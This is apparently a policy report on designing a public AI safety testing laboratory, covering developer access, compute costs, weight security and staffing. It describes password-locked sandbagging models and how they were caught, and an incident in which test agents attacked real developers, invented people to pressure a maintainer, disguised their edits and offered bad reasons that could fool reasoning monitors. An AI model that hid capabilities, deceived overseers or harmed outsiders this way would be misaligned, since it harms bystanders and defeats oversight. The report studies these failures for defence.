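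The models in the real game were much harder. One, called Cedar, was a large model trained to imitate a small one. When asked how many musical instruments were on a list, Cedar answered 8, the small model had answered 6, and the unlocked version of Cedar correctly answered 11. Someone reading Cedar's transcript would have seen an ordinary mistake by a weak model. The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on hacking tasks. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the text describing its tools, and the usual four-space indent locked the skill.

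The other three models were honest, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

The testers first spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and deception probes, and judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the double negatives set off false alarms and the testers did not trust the results enough.

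The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a weak model on one correct worked example cannot teach it very much, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the skill. Cedar improved sharply, and the testers raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But they still judged only two models correctly, because they ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks and had become less suspicious of it.

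Later analysis showed that training on a single example could restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, but only if the example came from a task on which they had been underperforming. A developer that let a laboratory fine-tune only on harmless examples might therefore be withholding the access needed to uncover hidden capabilities.

Some honest models also improved after training, so fine-tuning was better at recovering a hidden skill than at proving that a model had hidden one. For a weapons test, recovering the skill may be enough, since safeguards should match what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. To judge whether the model was sandbagging, the tester needs to know how much honest models normally improve. A public laboratory could learn this from several companies' models.

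Access to a model's internals may reveal hidden capabilities as well as fine-tuning does. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted activations in eleven password-locked models and recovered 94–101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores. An adjustment developed on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so a laboratory might not have to write dangerous training examples. But the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to sandbag, which a tester of a real model would not know.

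These experiments used models that researchers had trained to hide their skills. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being trained to. But a model that reasoned about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch. METR checked GPT-5's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the result.

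### What the companies grant now

| Agreement | Announced | Access described in public |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Research and testing, before and after release |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | The same |
| AISI with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, exchange of technical information, joint research |
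| AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | Research on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations |

According to NIST, the American agreements also cover classified testing, and experts from across the government may take part. NIST says developers frequently reduce or remove safeguards for these tests, but does not specify which developers or models. MeriTalk reports that the centre renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

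The British agreement with Google DeepMind is the easiest to examine because the government published the full text, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025). The agreement lasts 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not define "priority technical access". Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), goes a little further and promises access to "proprietary models, data and ideas". One of the joint projects is about monitoring models' reasoning.

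The only public documents about Microsoft's arrangements are two announcements, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* and UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The first describes plans to develop shared test data and procedures with the American centre, but neither gives detailed terms of access.

None of these public descriptions mentions fine-tuning, possession of the weights or a minimum testing time. The institutes may get all three in practice, but someone planning a new laboratory can't copy unpublished terms.

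Companies have given a private evaluator more access than these descriptions provide for. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. A government could reasonably ask for at least as much. However, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation.

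The access that developers voluntarily give a public institute can stop just as suddenly. Kelly notes that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month. In October the Trump administration dropped its request that companies withhold models from AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

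### Time, internal models and equal terms

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

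In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat failed runs. The sandbagging game gives some idea of how long a harder question takes. Its testers used 240 person-hours, or seven and a half working days for a team of four, and had prepared their methods beforehand. They still trained only four of the five models. All five were also far weaker than today's best, so 20 days for a new frontier model does not seem excessive.

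Developers worry that long tests will delay their releases. The results of a long test can also become out of date, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. The laboratory could reduce both problems by starting on an early version about a month before launch, while the developer is still doing its own tests. It would then need only a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests. If the results had changed much, it would ask for more time.

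Tests tied to a release date miss models that a company uses only internally. Such a model may write code or do research for months before any customer sees it, and some models never go on sale. METR's exercise in early 2026 therefore covered the models the companies were using at the time. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR has since listed a second exercise, from August to October.

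A public laboratory could visit each developer at fixed intervals and whenever the developer starts using a much more capable model internally. It would have to rely on the developer to report such a model, so the fixed visits would be a useful check on that reporting.

The laboratory also has to decide whether every developer should give the same access. Unequal access penalises the more open developers. If company A allows fine-tuning and company B allows only prompts, the laboratory will probably find more faults in A's model, and a reader may conclude that B's is safer. A common minimum level of access would avoid much of this problem.

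Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The first allows prompting and provides basic information, which may be enough for a minor update. The second adds partial internal access and fine-tuning for a significant jump in capability, and the third gives full access for a much larger jump or a release that depends on the result. Companies that accept the same rules could still give different access in a given month because their models differ. The laboratory should print the level beside every score and compare models only on tests it ran with the same access.

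### Where to run the tests

Testing through the developer's servers is the cheapest option and keeps the weights with the developer. The developer can also let testers use some internal tools through the same connection. But the laboratory's questions pass through the developer's machines, and a developer that kept them could train its next model on the answers. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", a promise not to store what they send, though testers can't easily check that it does this.

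Testers can get deeper access by working at the developer's offices, where they can also ask the engineers for help when something breaks. The developer can also show them training data and internal reports there, in a supervised reading room. But the developer controls the equipment and can see what the testers are interested in.

If the laboratory runs the model on its own machines, it controls the test and can repeat it later. This is probably the only suitable arrangement for highly classified questions. But the laboratory then holds a copy of the company's most valuable property, and may need to protect it to SL-5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

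For most purposes, remote access with fine-tuning and some internal tools seems the best starting point. The laboratory can keep its own facility for the few tests whose questions it cannot show a company.

Two technical methods might eventually make the choice easier. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the laboratory sends in encrypted questions. The hardware decrypts both only inside the enclave and releases the results, so neither side sees the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that the model it released was the one the laboratory had tested.

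Charnock and colleagues think both methods must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at once. In safety testing, if only scores leave the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts to check for cheating, so the parties would have to agree to release those too.

### Theft, leaks to rivals and delay

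Developers have good reason to worry about theft, because a laboratory that tested five companies' models without safeguards would attract criminals and foreign spies. The simplest protection is to limit what there is to steal. Accounts can expire when the test ends, each tester can get only the access the task requires, and logs can record who opened what. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated environments where people can analyse information with less risk of leaks.

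Leaks to rivals are harder to prevent because testers remember what they learn. A tester who has seen how one developer trains its models may unintentionally give another a hint by asking a well-informed question.

METR (2026) explains how it handles confidential work for several developers. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or see its replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as the name of a calendar event on a meeting-room screen. Staff should not even say that they lack access to a model, because a series of such denials would reveal which models they can access.

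Applied strictly, these rules would stop a public laboratory from comparing rival developers' models. The laboratory could keep a separate team for each developer and add a small comparison group that sees the results and selected transcripts, but not the companies' training secrets.

Contracts can also prevent a laboratory from sharing what it finds. OpenAI's published sample terms for outside testers make an unreleased model's outputs confidential, along with anything the tester discovers by using it. A laboratory that signed such terms could find a dangerous flaw in one developer's model, suspect that another developer's model had it too, and be unable to warn the second developer. The laboratory should insist on an exception that lets it describe a flaw to other developers without naming the source.

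Outside testing also takes up the time of company staff, who have to set up accounts, prepare documents and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to deal with testers and that everyone use standard procedures. A public laboratory could make less work for companies than separate evaluators would, because each company would have to negotiate and check security only once.

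### Signs of inadequate access

Someone judging a plan for a laboratory, or reading its reports, should be concerned if any of the following is true:

- The testers had only the version with full safeguards, but the report draws conclusions about what the model can do.
- The developer supplied summaries of the model's reasoning and withheld the original text.
- A test for weapons or hacking skills found little, and nobody tried fine-tuning on the same kind of task.
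- Usage limits or an expired account kept the testers from repeating doubtful runs.
- The company changed the model after the test, and nobody tested the final version.
- An important conclusion depends on the company's answers to questions, with no records to support them.
- The laboratory cannot find out which models the company is using internally.
- The report does not state how many days the testers had or what access they asked for and did not get.

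## Compute and secure facilities

A laboratory may need computers for four jobs: running tests, hosting developers' weights, experimenting on small or mid-sized models, and training frontier models. The costs range from thousands to billions of dollars, and the jobs need very different levels of security, so judging a request for "compute" requires knowing which job it is for.

The laboratory needs the least equipment when it tests a model through the developer's servers. It needs only ordinary computers to run its side of the test, such as the practice networks that agents try to break into. It may have to pay to use the model, as a customer would.

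To host weights, a laboratory needs its own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run and train most AI models. It doesn't need very many. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best GPUs would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. The estimate predates agents that could make good use of very long tests, so the upper figure is now safer to plan for.

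Renting 512 GPUs for a year at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost about $11 million. Each additional dollar per GPU-hour would add about $4.5 million a year. These figures exclude the cost of a building secure enough to hold the developers' model weights.

The same GPUs could run experiments on small and mid-sized models, such as training a model to sandbag and then trying to detect the sandbagging. A week of training on 64 GPUs would cost about $27,000 at the assumed price, so the laboratory could train 100 models with different hidden flaws for about $2.7 million. If the laboratory started from models with public weights, it would put no company's secrets at risk and could use shared machines.

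The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to shared machines worth more than £1.5 billion, in Britain's AI Research Resource and its exascale supercomputing programme. But that figure does not measure how much computing AISI gets. A government that wants to copy the arrangement should promise its testers a number of GPU-hours and a maximum wait, because they may have only a week or two before a release.

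Training frontier models costs far more than the other jobs. Juijn and colleagues want €35 billion over three years to give their European laboratory competitive computing, which is nearly €12 billion a year, or roughly a thousand times the rent for 512 GPUs. A small cluster would take too long to do the same work. A training run that kept Meta's 16,000 GPUs busy for a month would take 512 of them more than two and a half years, and the finished model would be badly out of date. A laboratory that studies other people's models does not need to budget for this training.

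### Why tests need more computing than they used to

An AI agent works on a task by writing out its reasoning, running commands and reading the results. Testers measure this work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and usually set a limit to keep a test affordable. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because most models got stuck well before they reached it.

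AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security laboratory Irregular, found that agents allowed up to 50 million tokens solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gave up to 12 models much higher limits than usual on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, hacking and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older parts with the model's own summary. The model could also keep working after submitting an answer, then submit another.

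A common measure of capability is the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete four times out of five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models on narrow cyber tasks. Progress also appears faster at the higher limit, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

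A low token limit hides much of what models can do because long tasks take more tokens. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

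Governments could make bad decisions if they relied on results from tests with a low token limit. A model that looked harmless in such a test might be dangerous in the hands of someone willing to pay for more tokens, and a comparison between two developers would be unfair if their models had different limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes as the number of tokens rises, instead of a single score. If performance is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

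More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. The cyber tests may slightly overstate the agents' ability, because the software signalled when they had succeeded. This matters less for hacking than for most work, since a real intruder can usually tell whether an attack worked.

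### What the computing would cost

The longer cyber tests were surprisingly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. But each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so if a doubling adds 5 percentage points, adding 20 takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 models a year on 71 tasks, the number in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, and gives each model five attempts at each task. At $10 each, the 7,100 runs would cost $71,000. Some tasks now need far longer runs. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. At the price per token of AISI's most expensive runs, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and 7,100 runs of that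 length would cost about $8.5 million.

The laboratory wouldn't need to make every run that long. It could start with a low limit and raise it only on tasks where the model was still making progress. AISI also describes a measure from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts at an attack cost $50 each and four of them work, each success costs $250. A government can use that figure to judge who could afford the attack, which it couldn't do from the 20% success rate alone.

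Researchers' own use of AI may cost more than the tests. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred researchers working 250 days a year would use $60 million of AI annually.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Renting 512 GPUs | 512 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 | $11.2 million |
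| Tests with up to 50 million tokens per run | 7,100 runs × $10 | $71,000 |
| Tests with 1 billion tokens per run | 7,100 runs × $1,200 | $8.5 million |
| AI for 100 researchers | 100 × $2,400 × 250 days | $60 million |

The $60 million figure is a rough estimate. A few heavy users could push the average well above the median, while a public laboratory might need less AI than a company that builds models. It might also get a discount, though it would then owe a favour to a company it was supposed to judge. Even half that amount would be a serious problem for existing plans. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that running CAISI+ would cost $67–155 million a year, including salaries. A laboratory that budgets for GPUs but not for its researchers' AI use might be unable to afford both.

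### Storing several companies' weights

SL-5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined for protecting model weights. The lower levels cover attacks by amateurs, criminals and less determined states. A facility at SL-5 should withstand the world's most capable states even when they make stealing the weights a top priority.

The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI+ to have a facility at this level. It cites Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, which found that no existing data centre or AI company was secure enough. The laboratory would therefore have to pay for new security research before it could finish the building.

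A rival developer could steal a frontier model to avoid the cost of training its own, and a criminal could steal one and strip out its safeguards. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that unreleased American weights are especially valuable to countries with less computing power. FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. A public laboratory could hold models from several companies in one place, perhaps alongside secret test questions about nuclear weapons.

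A laboratory that stores models from several developers needs better security than the developers themselves, because one break-in could expose every model. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of having their newest model stolen in a given year, which averages 0.1 stolen models a year. If the laboratory keeps copies of all five and also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the average doubles to 0.2. To limit the increase to 10%, the laboratory would have to reduce its chance of a break-in to 0.2%, a tenth of each developer's.

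The laboratory could also store fewer models at a time by deleting weights promptly. If each model stayed for only one month of the year, a thief who got in briefly would find fewer than one model on average. Prompt deletion costs almost nothing, but it would not help against an intruder who stayed hidden for the whole year.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a small SL-5 core, with no connection to outside networks, to hold the weights and run the most sensitive tests. The laboratory would borrow computers from the Department of Energy's national laboratories for everything else. A summary of the plan adds that the laboratory would also borrow classified facilities from the Energy and Defense departments for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate itself.

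This division is sensible because the national laboratories' machines already exist and the core takes a long time to build. Under the plan, the laboratory would arrange to borrow classified computers in the first six months but not begin building the core until the second year. The Federation concedes that without a secure core, the laboratory could not hold weights at acceptable risk and could do much less testing. A government should therefore order the core early and plan on testing through developers' servers for at least the first two years.

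Borrowed machines also carry risks. CSIS points out that national laboratories keep their classified nuclear systems on isolated networks but do much of their other research on more open ones. As the best-defended systems get harder to enter, attackers turn to weaker partners. A Chinese group known as Silk Typhoon has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets. Also, if foreign spies broke into a nuclear laboratory's computers to steal a commercial AI model, the US government might think they were after nuclear secrets and retaliate accordingly.

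The borrowed computers are best for models with public weights, experiments on small models, and practice networks that contain nothing secret. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, so a national laboratory can host a commercial model when the company agrees. But Los Alamos uses one company's models for its own research. A laboratory that tested competing companies' models there would have to convince each company that people working with its competitors could not access its weights.

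### The incident of July 2026

An SL-5 facility would protect developers from thieves, but not the public from an agent that the laboratory had connected to the internet. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. Each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common among evaluators. The agents ran inside virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems, and none tried to break out.

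Agents went beyond the task in 10 of the runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running malicious instructions.

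One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This was a security failure, and it also undermined the experiment because runs that share accounts are not independent trials.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

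AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. AISI had only general network monitoring and did not monitor the agents' actions in real time.

The institute made other mistakes. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that their alignment training made this unnecessary. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

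AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few organisations would publish so much about their own failure so quickly, and other evaluators could use the account to check their own systems for the same weakness.

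### Did the agent know its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, better information might have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published their results on 23 October. A few researchers from each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. A public laboratory could use the same arrangement for other incidents involving a company's model.

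In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's team took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

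After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it outright not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model finds bad arguments for whatever would complete the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

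Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, though it may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

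The experiment does not show exactly what Mythos 5 would do with proper instructions. Testers normally put rules in the task itself, where a model may give them more weight than it gives a line in its own notes. In AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, a plain rule about scope prevented most but not all attacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and both had a stake in the findings because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI has been giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review, which should be more persuasive than either organisation's assessment of itself.

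The invalid arguments are the most worrying finding for someone designing a test facility. A program that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning may accept a false explanation that the target is part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. A monitor should therefore check the addresses an agent contacts against a list of permitted ones, whatever the agent believes about them.

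### Containing the agents

Private evaluators have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

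Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed some tests that also had internet access. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and extended the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. A laboratory should budget for the computing and storage these searches require, because it may not know what to look for until months after a test.

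AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most of its testing, though it regarded these changes as only a first phase. Some of its most important tests had stopped for about two months while developers were releasing new models.

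Blocking the internet is the most reliable of these repairs, but it makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download software, and an agent that can't may seem less dangerous than it is. The laboratory can easily solve part of this problem by keeping local copies of the tools and documents an agent is likely to need, and having a person approve requests for anything else. Simulating the people and websites an attacker might use is much harder. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it suspected too often that it was in a simulation.

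In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and had taken steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A laboratory that tests several companies' models should therefore give each company its own environment, with no files or accounts left over from the others. Otherwise an agent could come across another company's secrets without anyone having broken in.

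The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain it. The guidance advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it only limited permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and to practise an emergency shutdown. AISI needed about an hour to stop everything on 28 July, which is long enough for an agent that works much faster than a person to do a lot.

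## Staff and budget

A public safety laboratory needs more than AI researchers. The Federation of American Scientists divides the staff of its proposed CAISI+ into four groups.

| Function | Share of staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 40–60% | Designing tests, and research on alignment and the inner workings of models |
| Security operations | 25–35% | Attacking models, judging whether they could help with weapons, protecting the laboratory |
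| Policy and strategy | 10–15% | Leadership, risk assessment, dealing with other agencies and countries |
| Support | 15–20% | Legal work, purchasing, running the computers, administration |

The researchers depend on evaluation engineers to build the practice networks and the software that runs the tests. The Federation budgets for these engineers separately in its plan for a National AI Laboratory, as experienced developers who prepare data and train and evaluate models.

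Weapons and cyber specialists with security clearance are probably the hardest staff to find, but the laboratory may need only a few of its own. The Federation thinks staff can do much of the security testing without classified information. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's duties in 2026, expects other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to help build the tests covering chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

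Serving competing developers takes extra people. If a laboratory with 100 technical staff assigned a separate team of eight to each of five developers, those teams would use 40 people, leaving 60 for all other work, including comparing models and doing the laboratory's own research.

### The pay gap

In 2025 the top salary on the US government's general pay scale was $195,200. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and they pay senior researchers at least five times the cap. That would be about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers.

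Bonuses cannot close the pay gap with AI companies. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 America First Policy Institute paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, an agency can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with special permission, but a general limit of $250,600 applies to salary and bonuses together. Someone on the top salary can therefore gain at most $55,400. Salvador and colleagues put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

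Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. For someone who joined a successful AI company early, this could matter more than the salary. A safety laboratory can hardly waive the rule, because a tester with shares in one developer would have a financial interest in the results of all the others.

### Ways to compete

Some special hiring powers save time but don't raise pay. Under "direct hire", an agency can skip most of the usual ranking and selection rules. The government has allowed this for technical AI jobs through 2028. Salvador and colleagues say that agencies often use direct hire, but attracting suitable candidates is harder than choosing among them.

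The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would put the American centre into law and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules at higher pay, up to the Vice President's official salary. That salary is under $300,000, so the centre would still pay much less than the companies. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

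An FFRDC, such as the proposed National AI Laboratory, avoids the federal pay scale because its staff work for an outside contractor, but the government still has to provide the money. The Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That comes to about $186,000 per employee, including equipment and overhead, which is less than the top federal salary alone. The new laboratory would need a much larger budget per person to compete with AI companies for staff. It would also take about 18 months to set up, so it could not solve an immediate shortage.

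Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government". On its website, it advertises its computing power, its early access to models and its backing from the prime minister's office, but does not mention pay. No single developer can offer early access to its rivals' models. The institute has attracted some senior people, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. An American office could copy the start-up culture, but it would still have to obey the federal pay cap.

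Researchers may also accept less money for more freedom. The Federation argues that many senior people in industry cannot choose their own problems or publish much, and that many top researchers have looked for university jobs despite far lower salaries. This gives a public laboratory an advantage in hiring only if it publishes. The American centre lost much of that advantage in June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

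A laboratory can also recruit by borrowing people for a year or two. At a House hearing in July 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said the American centre should be able to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal programme lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research and development centres, and share the cost. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, to place 1,000 people at a time in technical jobs for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that many technical people would consider public service, though few of them may be qualified to test frontier models.

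Salvador and colleagues propose adding a reserve of private-sector staff who work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This would suit an agency that wants to improve its software, but not a laboratory that tests competing products. An OpenAI engineer who spent four months a year examining Anthropic's unreleased models would take that knowledge back to OpenAI. The laboratory would do better to borrow staff from universities and non-profits.

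Short terms also increase the amount of training needed and the share of each term spent waiting for security clearance. If 100 people each stayed two years, the laboratory would have to train 50 replacements a year. If clearance took six months, someone on a two-year term would spend a quarter of it unable to do classified work.

### Recruitment and departures since 2025

The American centre has hired well despite the pay cap. In July 2026, Transformer wrote that it was widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. The centre may find it harder to keep such people, as ABC News reported departures in November, though not how many.

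Government jobs are also less secure than they used to be. In October 2025 the Commerce Department dismissed staff at several agencies, including NIST, the centre's parent body, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A government filing gave the total across the department as about 600, while a department official said it was closer to 440. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. It isn't clear whether the centre lost anyone, but researchers choosing between a company and the government probably noticed the dismissals.

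Security clearance can delay when a laboratory's recruits start work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was rebuilding after cuts the year before, so its backlog may have been unusually large. A new laboratory could lose less time by starting applications early and giving recruits work on models with public weights while they wait.

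Britain's record is more encouraging. Transformer put the total staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI) at more than three times the American centre's. AISI also says it is "scaling quickly", but its figure of "over 100" technical staff is too vague to confirm this, and the AI minister was still using much the same figure in October 2026.

### Existing and proposed budgets

Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which is why some writers put its budget at $15 million. Much of the disagreement about how the centre's budget compares with AISI's comes from whether the loan is counted. ABC News leaves it out and puts AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer includes it and puts the figure at almost six times.

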